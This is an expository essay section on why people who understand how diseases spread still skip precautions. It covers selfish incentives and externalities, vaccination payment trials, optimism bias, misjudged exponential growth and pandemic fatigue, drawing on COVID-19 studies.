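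The model had no direct path from knowledge to behaviour, so it does not show that knowledge affects behaviour through attitudes. Its details are also hard to believe. Knowing more about transmission went with much more confidence in one's ability to take precautions, while knowing more about symptoms went with much less. Results like that often arise when two measures overlap too much for a model to separate their effects.

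In the same survey, 22% of medicine and pharmacy students had moderate or high knowledge, compared with 7% of students in the humanities and related faculties. Yet 53% of the medicine and pharmacy students reported taking good precautions, compared with 62% of the humanities group. More knowledge did not go with more care here, though the groups may have differed in other ways and all the answers were self-reported.

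In *Trust vs. knowledge during COVID-19*, Yaddanapudi, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that trust predicted preventive behaviour better than knowledge did. They surveyed 1,000 people in Germany and 1,000 in India in June 2023, testing their knowledge of the virus with 15 true-or-false questions. The Germans knew more, but the Indians reported taking almost every precaution more often. In both countries, trust was linked to all the preventive behaviours, while knowledge had only a limited link to them.

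The measure of trust may have contributed to this result. It combined trust in scientists and the government with trust in oneself, friends and family to take precautions in a future health crisis. People who expect to take precautions next time are likely to say they took them last time, whatever they think of scientists. Respondents also had to remember how they had behaved in early 2020. The Indian sample does not represent the country, since 79% of it had a bachelor's or master's degree.

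Raising trust may not change behaviour much either. Trust in government was only weakly correlated with following COVID-19 guidelines in the meta-analysis that Albarracín and colleagues cite (r = 0.11). Programmes to make institutions more trustworthy had an average odds ratio of only 1.27. As with knowledge, programmes to raise trust may have less effect than the correlation suggests.

### When the patient is a doctor

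Doctors are a good test of the idea that people fail to follow medical advice because they know too little. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) compared doctors in the US military with other military personnel when both were patients, looking at whether they received care that experts consider worthwhile and avoided care they consider wasteful. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the doctors in that study did only slightly better.

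That result suggests a rough upper limit on what information can do for patients, since no campaign will teach the public as much medicine as doctors know. One explanation is that even nearly fully informed patients tend to go along with whoever is treating them, as the researchers suggested in a passage quoted by The Hospitalist. Doctors may therefore leave the decisions to others when they become patients.

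Finkelstein and colleagues found a larger and more surprising difference in Sweden. They used national records of nearly six million people to check whether patients' purchases of prescription drugs followed 63 official guidelines. These included taking statins after a heart attack, and avoiding certain sleeping pills in old age and certain antidepressants in pregnancy. The researchers counted people as having access to medical expertise if they, their partner, a parent or a child had a medical degree. They compared this group with others of the same sex and similar age, income, education and place of residence.

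People with a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 50.6% of the time, 3.8 percentage points less than people without one. For people who were doctors themselves, the gap was 8.4 points. The data come from pharmacy records, so patients could not exaggerate their compliance, and cost was probably a minor factor because Swedish patients pay little for their drugs.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Doctors are richer than average, but richer people tend to follow guidelines more, so income would narrow the gap. Being more comfortable with taking drugs would make doctors and their families worse at following guidelines to avoid a drug, but no worse at following guidelines to take one. They fell short by similar amounts on both, 3.4 points and 2.9 points.

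The best-supported explanation is that medical knowledge gives people reasons, or the confidence, to make exceptions. A guideline is a general rule, and a doctor may see that it does not suit a particular patient. In pregnancy, doctors and their families fell short by 2.3 points on guidelines against drugs that women should take only when clearly necessary, and by 1.2 points on guidelines against drugs that pregnant women should not take at all. For other guidelines, the strength of the evidence made no clear difference.

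Some of these exceptions were surely justified, but the records cannot show how many. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite evidence that patients do worse when their doctors depart from prescribing guidelines, so some of the exceptions may reflect overconfidence. The study also does not show that knowledge is useless to patients, because the records show only the net result. Knowledge may help some people follow a guideline they would have misunderstood and lead others to reject one they would have obeyed.

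The shortfall was largest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. Swedish guidelines recommend starting with a drug that kills a narrow range of bacteria, because heavy use of broader drugs helps resistant bacteria spread. The patient bears the small risk that the narrow drug will fail, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A doctor who understands this has a reason to follow the guideline for the sake of others, but also a reason to make an exception for her own child.

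## When does it pay to know and not act?

The harm that resistant bacteria do to strangers is an externality, the economists' term for a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Infectious diseases produce many externalities because anyone who catches a disease may pass it on. Someone who cares little about the people they might infect can understand exactly how a virus spreads, reason correctly, and still go out with a cough.

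### Adding up the reasons

The rule in the first section, Δp × H > C, put all the harm from an infection into a single figure, H. Economists separate the harm to the person who decides from the harm to everyone else. On their account, a person takes a precaution when

(fall in own risk × own loss) + (weight on others × expected harm spared to others) > cost

A person's own loss is how bad an infection would be for her, which economists express as the amount she would pay to avoid it. The weight is how much she counts a dollar of someone else's loss compared with a dollar of her own. At 0% she considers only herself, and at 100% she counts everyone equally.

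These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. A woman who feels well is deciding whether to wear a mask on an outing that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of infection. The mask would cut that risk by 30%. An infection would cost her $500, and she values avoiding the mask's discomfort at $0.50. There is also a 1% chance that she is already infected without knowing it. If so, she would infect 0.1 other people on average, at a cost of $5,000 to each, and the mask would also cut her risk of infecting others by 30%.

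benefit to her = 0.001 × 0.30 × $500 = $0.15

benefit to others = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.30 × $5,000 = $1.50

Her own benefit from wearing the mask is $0.35 less than the cost, but wearing it saves the people around her $1.50 on average. She therefore wears it only if she values their benefit at least 0.35 ÷ 1.50, or about 23%, as much as her own. If she values it only 10% as much, she is right, by her own standards, to leave the mask at home.

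The example assumes that other people would lose ten times as much as she would, which is modest for COVID-19. *Covid-19 Infection Externalities* (Bethune and Korinek, 2020) combined early death rates with a value of $10.3 million per life, based on US government guidance. It estimated that an infection cost a man in his twenties about $3,500 on average and a man of 80 or over about $219,000.

Changing one assumption at a time shows when the mask is worth wearing:

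| Situation | Benefit to her | Benefit to others | Weight on others needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections are a tenth as common | $0.015 | $0.15 | Over 300% |
| The original example | $0.15 | $1.50 | 23% |
| Infections are four times as common | $0.60 | $6.00 | None |
| She knows that she is infected | $0 | $150 | 0.3% |

A mask isn't worth wearing when infections are rare, even for someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight, but when infections are common, even a completely selfish person wears one.

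Once she tests positive, she no longer has a selfish reason to be careful, since a mask cannot protect her from an infection she already has, but the benefit to others becomes a hundred times larger. Very little concern for other people is then enough to justify wearing a mask. Staying at home costs much more. If ten days away from work cost her $1,000 in wages, and going in would infect one colleague who would lose $5,000, she stays at home only if she gives his losses at least 20% as much weight as her own. Sick pay that replaced 90% of her wages would lower that threshold to 2%.

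### Why caution follows cases

The risk of an outing depends on how common the disease is, which depends in turn on how careful people are. Economists study this loop by adding decisions to a standard model of epidemics, which divides the population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered and are immune. If each person weighs only their own losses, an epidemic runs roughly as follows:

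1. While few people are infected, an outing carries little risk and everyone goes out as usual.
2. The virus spreads and the risk rises, so people who have not had it go out less.
3. With fewer meetings, infections level off and then fall.
4. The risk falls too, so people go out more, and the virus keeps circulating until so many are immune that it dies out. This point is called herd immunity.

Throughout, each person does what is best for them given what everyone else is doing. Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium.

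Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, found an exact solution for a model of this kind. At any moment,

cut in contacts = ½ × cost of catching the disease × share who will never catch it × share infected now

with the cost in units set by how unpleasant it is to avoid people. If the share infected doubles, people cut their contacts by twice as much. The researchers point out that this is simple enough for ordinary people to use as a rule of thumb.

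In the same model, people can know everything about a disease and barely react to it. Suppose an infected person would infect four others if nobody took care. The researchers' thresholds imply that people hardly change their behaviour if catching the disease is less bad than complete isolation for about four times as long as an infection lasts. They keep their distance for long only if it is worse than isolation for about nine times as long. Even when infection is very harmful, they never cut contacts enough to stop an outbreak before many people are immune.

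*Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination* (Avery, Chen and McAdams, 2024) models a disease that, like COVID-19, can infect people again as their immunity wears off. It shows why selfish people settle on partial caution. If nobody took care, the disease would be so common that each person would gain by skipping their least important outings. But if everyone isolated completely, the disease would disappear and nobody would have a reason to keep isolating.

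In their example, each infected person would infect three others without precautions, and immunity lasts a little over six months. With selfish caution, the share of people infected at any time settles at about 2.2%. With no caution, their equations give about 3.2%, so selfish caution prevents roughly three infections in ten. The researchers chose the figures to resemble COVID-19 in 2020 but warn against reading them as a forecast.

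They also found that rewarding one precaution gives people less reason to take others. Subsidising vaccines still reduces infections overall, but subsidising distancing can raise or lower them, partly because people who feel safer when distancing have less reason to get vaccinated.

Behaviour during the pandemic fits the general pattern. *Externality and COVID-19* (Leeson and Rouanet, 2021) cites research that attributes most of the fall in Americans' social and commercial activity to private choices, and finds that much of the fall came before governments acted. In Japan, changes in daily infections accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in social activity, and government measures for the rest. These studies show that people responded to danger, but not whether they were protecting themselves or other people.

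### What selfish caution leaves out

Bethune and Korinek estimated how much harm selfish people ignore. They compared selfish people's choices with those of an imaginary planner who counts everyone's losses, using a model of the United States in April 2020 with 1% of the population infected.

In the model, an additional infection costs the person who catches it about $80,000 but costs society about $286,000, because that person may infect others, who may infect others in turn. Someone who considers only the cost to themselves therefore ignores 72% of the harm.

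Infected people have no selfish reason to be careful, so they go about their lives as normal. Only people who can still catch the virus cut back on activities that involve contact, to 65% of normal when 1% of the population is infected and to 25% when 5% is. Economic output falls by 8% at first and is still 5% below normal after almost two years, by which time about half the population has had the disease.

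The planner does the reverse, isolating infected people almost completely for about eight weeks and letting everyone else live nearly as usual. The disease dies out, and output falls by only 0.5%. However, this requires knowing who is infected. If nobody knows, the planner has to restrict everyone, output falls by 17%, and the social cost of an extra infection rises to about $576,000. (The abstract says $586,000, but the rest of the paper gives $576,000.)

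The difference is larger still for vaccination. When nobody is immune, getting vaccinated is worth $26,000 to the person vaccinated and $430,000 to society. Once about 60% of people are immune, the personal value drops to $1,800 because infection is much less likely. Someone who understands herd immunity therefore has a selfish reason to rely on others to get vaccinated.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a planner could eliminate the virus. The model leaves out travel, which can bring a virus back, and it assumes lifelong immunity. Schnyder and colleagues assumed instead that the epidemic would end in herd immunity, and they concluded that selfish behaviour comes fairly close to the best possible outcome. How much people lose by acting selfishly in these models therefore depends largely on what cooperation could have achieved.

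The assumption that people are wholly selfish is also too strong. In the British survey by Smith and colleagues, nearly half of those who thought they had COVID-19 said they had stayed at home. Some were too ill to go out and others may have feared a fine, but concern for other people presumably kept some at home.

### Can people be too careful?

Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Optimizing Model of Epidemics*, reached the opposite conclusion about a disease for which nobody expects a vaccine. If the epidemic can end only through herd immunity, about 60% of people must catch the disease before the rest are safe. Each person would like to be among the other 40%, so everyone avoids contact and hopes that others will be infected first, which the paper calls a "rat race to shield".

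In one set of simulations, an epidemic in which nobody takes care reaches herd immunity in about 20 weeks, and only 3.6% of people escape infection. When people are selfishly cautious, 40% escape, but reaching herd immunity takes about 80 weeks. A planner would tell people to go out more than they do when they are selfishly cautious, because the delay spares hardly anyone beyond the number that herd immunity would protect anyway. On this view, a young person who carries on as normal may help others by ending the epidemic sooner.

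The argument holds only if there is no vaccine. When people expect one, postponing an infection may prevent it, and in the same model selfish people take too little care. The argument also assumes that recovered people stay immune, which turned out to be false for COVID-19. It therefore does little to justify ignoring precautions while vaccines were on the way, though it may apply better to a disease people can catch only once.

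Leeson and Rouanet accept that people harm others by passing on infections, but they think economists exaggerate the problem. They compare an uninfected person who stands close to others with a factory that pollutes a pond. The factory saves money by polluting and has no reason to stop as the pond gets dirtier. The uninfected person also risks their own health, and that risk grows as the disease spreads, so selfishness limits the harm. Leeson and Rouanet acknowledge that this does not apply to a selfish person who is already infected.

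They next argue that people mostly meet on private property they choose to visit. Shops, airlines and employers compete for customers and staff, so they have reason to require masks, limit numbers or pay sick workers to stay at home. A customer who knows the rules and comes in anyway has accepted the remaining risk, much as a worker accepts a dangerous job for higher pay.

This argument works better for a supermarket than for the party Petra went to. Her host could have turned away anyone with a cough, and the guests could have stayed at home, but the guests could not accept a risk they did not know about. Their grandparents, whom they might infect the next day, had no say. Leeson and Rouanet concede this point about infections carried from one place to another, and consider it the best argument for government action.

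Finally, they argue that the harm one person does to another cannot exceed the cost of avoiding it. If a hazmat suit gave complete protection, exposure to the virus could be no worse for anyone than the trouble of wearing the suit. They therefore consider the $286,000 estimate far too high.

The flaw in this argument is that people do not know in advance who will be infected, so everyone at risk has to take the precaution. In the mask example, 1,000 outings with a mask cost $500 in discomfort and prevent 0.3 infections, or about $1,700 per infection prevented. That is well below the $5,000 that each infection costs other people, but far more than the price of one mask. In Bethune and Korinek's model, an extra infection does the most harm when nobody knows who is infected, because everyone then has to be careful.

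### Paying people to get vaccinated

If people neglect precautions because most of the benefit goes to others, paying people to take precautions should help. Vaccination is a good test of this because researchers can check official records of who was vaccinated instead of relying on what people say.

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49, run just as vaccines became available to their age groups. The researchers offered some participants 200 kronor, about $24, for getting vaccinated within 30 days. In the comparison group, 71.6% got vaccinated in that time, and the payment raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points. The effect was similar for rich and poor.

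Other participants received no money but did a short exercise meant to persuade them. Some took a quiz about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, some listed four people who would benefit if they were vaccinated, and some wrote down arguments that might convince someone else. In the decision rule, the quiz could change their estimate of their own risk, and the list could increase the weight they gave to others. Writing down arguments raised the share who said they intended to get vaccinated by 2.7 percentage points. None of the exercises had a clear effect on how many people got vaccinated, although the results are consistent with an increase of a point or two.

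The payment's small effect suggests that only about 4% of these Swedes were close enough to indifferent for $24 to change their decision. Most of the others would have been vaccinated without the payment, and they received most of the money. The payments came to about $430 for each additional person vaccinated.

The payment might only have made people get vaccinated sooner. *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested this by following 5,324 Swedes for 22 months after they were offered different rewards for a booster in early 2022.

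| Reward for a booster within 30 days | Vaccinated within 30 days | Lead over the "none" group after 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| $20 | 45% | 8.6 points |
| A 1% chance of $2,000 | 41% | 7.2 points |
| A $20 donation to charity | 37% | 0.6 points |
| A choice of the three rewards | 43% | 6.8 points |

About two-thirds of the guaranteed payment's effect lasted, and it cost roughly $105 for each person who would otherwise have gone without a booster for the whole period. The payment probably worked better than in 2021 because less public pressure to have a booster left more people undecided. The donation mostly brought forward boosters that people would have had anyway. If participants had valued $20 for a charity as much as $20 for themselves, the two rewards should have worked equally well.

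### Where payments failed

*Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Chang, Jacobson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial among 2,701 unvaccinated members of a Californian plan under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers offered some of them $10 or $50 to get vaccinated. In the comparison group, 8.8% got vaccinated within 30 days, and neither payment raised the rate, according to *Providing Financial Incentives and Behavioral Nudges to Encourage Covid-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL. The estimates rule out even fairly small increases, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Can Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*.

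The decision rule can explain this result. These people had already turned down a free vaccine for weeks, so $50 was probably too little to change many of their minds. Someone who believes a vaccine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing her $100,000 worth of harm would want at least $100 to take it, even if her belief is wrong.

The rule is harder to reconcile with the possibility that payments put some people off. Vaccination fell by 4.5 percentage points with the $10 offer and 4.7 with the $50 offer among participants aged 40 and over, and by 4.2 with the $50 offer among supporters of Donald Trump. People may have taken the money as a sign that the vaccine was dangerous. However, these declines come from an exploratory analysis, and examining enough subgroups will turn up some differences by chance. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* reviews a wider range of studies and finds little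 evidence that payments reduce vaccination.

A trial in Ravensburg, Germany, covered almost every adult in the city, 41,548 people. Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, randomly chose households in which one adult received a letter from the city offering up to €40 for getting vaccinated at one of seven public events. Of the 5,016 people who received the offer, 87 got vaccinated at those events, compared with 99 of the 5,016 people chosen in the same way from other households.

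People who lived with someone who had received the offer were also slightly less likely to get a booster at the public events, at 1.0% compared with 1.3%. The drop came entirely from the first event, where the offer could not have achieved much because queues were long and doses ran out. It disappeared when the researchers included events that the city added later. The researchers counted only vaccinations at the public events, so the trial does not show whether people went to their own doctors instead.

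Results from American lotteries are mixed. Ohio's Vax-a-Million offered large weekly prizes in May and June 2021, and nearly 3.5 million adults entered. According to *Impact of incentives on COVID-19 vaccination*, lotteries changed vaccination rates only slightly, while most studies of payments found an increase. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite two analyses of the state lotteries that found positive effects and two that found little or none. The state programmes are hard to judge because states did not choose at random who could enter. The Swedish lottery did better, perhaps because a 1% chance is much easier to take seriously than a tiny chance of a fortune.

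Ternovski and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 randomised trials that found small positive effects of payments overall.

### What incentives leave unexplained

Unlike ignorance, selfish incentives explain why people take more care when cases rise and stop when cases fall, why young people take less care than old people, and why a small payment persuades some people who already know the facts to take precautions. In some of these cases, not acting is also best for everyone, because the burden of a precaution can outweigh its benefit.

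Incentives help less with people who have already decided vaccination is worthwhile. In the comparison group of the first Swedish trial, 83.2% said they intended to get vaccinated within 30 days, but only 71.6% did. At least about one in seven of those who intended to get vaccinated did not, although the vaccine was free.

An economist could reply that the trip turned out to be more trouble than people expected. That may be true, but a similar reply could explain almost any behaviour. Nobody can directly observe how much a person cares about others or dreads an illness, so an economist can always choose values that make the behaviour look rational. Researchers can test the theory only by changing one factor, such as the cost, and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted.

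A later Californian trial included 57,893 people who were due for a booster. J-PAL reports that a reminder message raised the share who got a booster from 2.65% to about 3.5%, and that offering $25 as well added nothing. A message does not make a vaccine safer or a disease worse. It may save people the effort of remembering, but it is odd that this raised uptake when $25 did not.

The decision rule also depends on each person's own estimate of the risk. If the woman in the mask example believes infections are a tenth as common as they really are, she will leave the mask at home even if she cares about strangers as much as herself. Her reasoning is sound, but other people still lose $1.50 on average.

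## How do people judge their own risk?

Someone can understand a disease and still underestimate its danger in this way. Petra knows that the virus builds up in closed rooms, but she also has to estimate how many people in her city are infected this week, how likely she is to be one of them, and how many of the guests could catch it from her. Psychologists use the term risk perception for a person's judgement of how likely and how bad an outcome would be for them. These judgements go wrong in several ways, and knowing how the virus spreads does little to prevent that.

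### Safer than other people

Many people accept that a danger is common but think they are less likely than others to be affected, which psychologists call comparative optimism. As McColl, Debin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students about 45 health problems. On average, the students thought they were less likely than their fellow students to suffer from 34 of them.

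McColl and colleagues surveyed 12,378 volunteers from flu-monitoring websites in France, Italy, Switzerland and the UK at three points between February and early April 2020. Participants estimated their own risk of catching the virus in the coming weeks, and how many of every 100 people in their country were at risk. The median estimate of their own risk rose from at most 1% to between 10% and 20%, while the median estimate for other people rose from at most 1% to more than 50%. After the first survey, between 49% of participants (in Switzerland) and 63% (in Italy) rated their own risk as lower than other people's.

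By the last survey, however, these participants' main error was to overestimate other people's risk, and they did not underestimate their own. Governments estimated that about 5% of people in France, Italy and Switzerland had been infected, and 15% in the UK.

Many of them may also have been right to think they were safer than average. Suppose that 10 people in a village of 100 work in crowded places and each have a 20% chance of infection this month, while the other 90 each have a 2% chance. The average risk is 3.8%, so those 90 would be right to say their risk is below average. People who volunteer to report their symptoms every week are also probably more careful than most.

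The bias may matter more for the danger people pose to others. In *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, about 1,000 people put their own chance of catching COVID-19 at 33% and their peers' at 42%. The gap was wider for the chance of passing it on, which they put at 37% for themselves and 52% for their peers. They put the risk of dying once infected at 11% for both themselves and their peers, which was far too high for most adults.

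People seem to be most optimistic about outcomes they think they control. Among the roughly 8,700 respondents in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, comparative optimism was strong for catching the virus (d = 0.80) and weaker for how ill it would make them (d = 0.35). They thought they could do a good deal to avoid infection but little to make it milder, and this difference explained a small part of the gap in optimism.

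Experiments have also tested how people respond when they learn the true risk. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025), 123 people in France estimated their chances of various misfortunes, learned how common each one was, and then estimated again. A person who had guessed 40% for something that happens to 30% of people received good news, and a person who had guessed 20% received bad news. Before the pandemic, people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. This bias had disappeared in the groups tested in spring 2020 and May 2021, because people responded less to good news, but it was back in the group tested in June 2022. Each group had only about 30 people, so the evidence for this timing is suggestive at best.

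Some psychologists doubt that optimistic update bias exists. Garrett and Sharot (2017) reply in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the critics' methods are flawed and that the bias appears for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

It is also unclear how much optimism affects behaviour. McColl and colleagues found that comparative optimists were less likely than others to wear masks, use hand gel or avoid people who looked ill, but washed their hands and avoided public transport about as often. *Do unbiased people act more rationally?* reports that people who rated their own risk as the same as everyone else's were less willing to get vaccinated than either optimists or pessimists. Perhaps people often answer "the same as everyone else" when they have not thought much about it.

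### Expecting a straight line

People also misjudge how quickly the danger around them is growing. Suppose a city has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. In 30 days it doubles ten times:

100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400

Someone who sees 100 new cases in the first three days, and expects another 100 every three days after that, arrives at a very different figure:

100 + 10 × 100 = 1,100

This error would make Petra badly misjudge the risk of a party planned for the end of the month. If the city has a million residents, all the cases are still infectious and her guests are typical residents, the chance that at least one of forty guests is infected is about 4% with 1,100 cases and about 99% with 102,400.

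The same error leads people to underestimate the value of precautions. If people took enough care for cases to double every six days instead of every three, the city would have 3,200 cases after 30 days, 97% fewer.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020. They first asked people to guess the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did.

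In another of the studies, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated what the total would be in 15 days. One group estimated it directly, while the other first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were about 2.7 times as high, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Many people worked out what the doubling rate implied only when the researchers took them through it in steps.

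People can know how the coronavirus spreads and still underestimate how fast cases grow. All the German students surveyed for *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* knew that people without symptoms can pass the virus on, yet 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. In another study, reminding people that they tend to forget how growth speeds up reduced this error and increased support for distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar result in Germany.

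Lammers and colleagues measured approval of distancing, and approving of it is easier than doing it. Higher forecasts are also not always more accurate. At the same rate of doubling, 100 cases would grow to the whole population of the world in under 80 days. Real epidemics slow well before that, partly because people take more care. Projecting a straight line tends to underestimate cases over the next two weeks, but projecting constant doubling tends to overestimate them over the next three months.

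### Harm that nobody sees

Experience might correct people's estimates of their risk if careless acts usually did visible harm, but most don't. If Petra infects someone at the party, the guest will fall ill days later and may never suspect her. If she stays at home and prevents an infection, nobody will know. Either way, she is sure to notice only whether she enjoyed her evening.

Even someone who pays close attention to her own record can learn little from it. Suppose, as in the mask example, that each outing carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of infection. After 100 outings, about 90% of people will not have caught anything. If the risk is really three times as high, 74% still won't have. Imagine a woman who starts out thinking that the two levels of risk are equally likely and then stays healthy for 100 outings. The probability she should now give to the lower risk is

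0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.74) = 55%

That is barely higher than the 50% she started with. She may well feel that 100 safe outings have proved her right.

McColl and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for the optimism they found. Even at the peak of the first wave, most participants knew nobody among their family, friends or colleagues who had caught the virus, so they may have come to think of infection as something that happened to other people. McColl and colleagues also cite a British study of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, in which people with second-hand experience of the disease took more precautions. This survey evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence on growth, because people who know someone who was infected may differ in other ways, such as where they live.

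### Growing used to a threat

People usually react less to something alarming the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. A daily death toll that kept people indoors in the first month of a pandemic may hardly affect them in the eighth. People can also get used to a precaution, so that it bothers them less.

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries between April and November 2020. It compared each later period with the first 30 days after a country introduced restrictions, adjusting for how strict the rules were at the time. The table shows the average change in adherence on a five-point scale.

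| Behaviour | After 150–180 days | After 210–240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Phone location data from 124 countries showed the same decline and partial recovery in distancing, so the pattern does not depend on self-reports.

The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for trends in deaths and for how often people searched for COVID-19 online. People may therefore have become less afraid of the same level of danger, although the researchers did not measure fear directly. The later recovery was much smaller after the adjustment, which suggests that people were partly responding to rising deaths. Fading fear cannot explain mask use, which kept rising even during the European summer, when the risk seemed low.

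### Is pandemic fatigue real?

The World Health Organization instead attributed declining adherence to "pandemic fatigue", a loss of motivation to follow advice after months of hardship. The British and Swedish governments also assumed that people would tire of restrictions. Many behavioural scientists objected that the evidence for this was only anecdotal.

One objection to blaming fatigue is that if the only sign of it is that people take fewer precautions, it cannot explain why they take fewer. Lack of money, a changed view of the risk and weaker enforcement could also lead people to take fewer precautions. Petherick and colleagues found little support for money as the main cause, since distancing did not fall faster in poor countries or among unemployed people. They could not rule out weaker enforcement, and they expect that there were several causes.

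Their results also do not fit the simplest account of fatigue, in which adherence keeps falling as people tire. Distancing recovered somewhat after about six months, and mask wearing never fell. Someone who tires of staying away from friends may not tire of wearing a mask, which takes little effort and becomes familiar.

Researchers have since measured fatigue separately from behaviour. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. Those who felt more weary of the advice also said they followed it less. In an accompanying experiment with 1,584 people, increasing their fatigue made them less willing to follow the advice in future. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people's acceptance of a lockdown depended mainly on how long it would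 last, and much less on how strict it was.

Evidence that fatigue had a large effect on behaviour is harder to find. For *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Siebenhofer, Könczöl and colleagues interviewed 1,003 people by phone in two Austrian states. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence was 0.11 lower among people with the highest possible fatigue score than among otherwise similar people with the lowest. Even that may overstate the effect, because one fatigue question was whether people were unwilling to follow rules that changed so often, which is close to asking whether they followed them.

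A Dutch study of 20,475 people, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, found that adherence was mostly stable from December 2020 to March 2022. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* reports a gradual decline in Sweden, but vaccines were widely available by the last questionnaire, so people may have seen less need for other precautions. Fatigue appears to be a real feeling that weakens people's intentions, but it probably explains only part of the decline in distancing in 2020.

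### Does feeling at risk make people act?

Correcting people's estimates of their own risk will change their behaviour only if they act on those estimates, and surveys suggest that they hardly do. The first five correlations in the table come from meta-analyses cited by Albarracín and colleagues, and the last two from Leonard and colleagues' review of mask wearing. The right-hand column uses the same bell-curve assumption as before, where 50 would mean no relationship.

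| Feeling or belief | Behaviour | r | Of 100 people above average on the first, how many are above average on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing oneself at risk of HIV | Using condoms | 0.06 | 52 |
| Worry about HIV | Using condoms | 0.09 | 53 |
| Thinking HIV severe | Using condoms | 0.02 | 51 |
| Anxiety about COVID-19 | Protective behaviour | 0.12 | 54 |
| Fear of COVID-19 | Protective behaviour | 0.24 | 58 |
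| Worry about COVID-19 | Wearing a mask | 0.06 | 52 |
| Seeing oneself at risk of COVID-19 | Wearing a mask | 0.09 | 53 |

Neither of the mask correlations was statistically significant. Each rests on only three studies, so the data are also compatible with a modest link.

These correlations probably understate how much feeling at risk leads people to take precautions, because people who take them know they are safer and so feel less at risk. Suppose 100 people believe they have a 20% chance of catching a disease if they do nothing, and 60 of them take a precaution that cuts their risk to 5%. Another 100 people believe their chance is 10%, and 20 of them take the precaution, which cuts their risk to 2.5%. In this example, feeling at greater risk triples the number of people who act.

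In a hypothetical survey of 200 people, those who take a precaution against a disease put their chance of catching it at 4.4% on average, and those who don't put it at 13.3%. Taking the precaution can lower people's estimates of their own risk, but a researcher who saw only these answers might conclude that feeling at risk makes people careless. In real surveys, this effect may roughly cancel out the tendency of people who feel at risk to take precautions, leaving a correlation near zero between perceived risk and precaution.

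Researchers can address this problem by asking people how likely they would be to catch the disease if they took no precautions, or by following the same people over time. Early pandemic research rarely addressed it. All 31 studies reviewed by Clavel, Badr and colleagues (2021) in *Risk Perceptions, Knowledge and Behaviors of General and High-Risk Adult Populations* surveyed people only once.

The Austrian survey's results may reflect this problem. How likely people thought they were to be infected did not predict whether they followed the rules, but how dangerous they thought infection would be to their own health did, slightly. Avoiding crowds lowers the chance of infection but does not make the illness milder, so taking care should change only people's estimates of their chance of infection. The HIV figures do not fit this explanation, since thinking the disease severe had almost no link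 with condom use. That may be because nearly everyone thinks HIV is severe.

Experiments can test whether feeling at risk changes behaviour, because the researchers decide whose sense of risk to raise. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) combined experiments that had succeeded in making people feel more at risk. Feeling more at risk did change behaviour, but only a little. The average effect was d = 0.31 on intentions, from 217 comparisons, and d = 0.23 on behaviour, from 93. An effect of 0.23 means that the average person who felt more at risk took more care than about 59% of the comparison group.

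A typical warning will achieve less than the meta-analysis found, because the meta-analysis left out experiments that failed to raise people's sense of risk. Albarracín and colleagues cite meta-analyses of messages about risk and fear with average effects of d = 0.20 and 0.14.

Raising people's sense of risk had its largest effects, 0.98 on intentions and 0.45 on behaviour, when the experiments also convinced them that a precaution worked and that they could carry it out. In the rule from the first section, someone who thinks masks are useless puts Δp, the difference her choice makes to the risk, at zero, so frightening her further gives her no reason to wear one.

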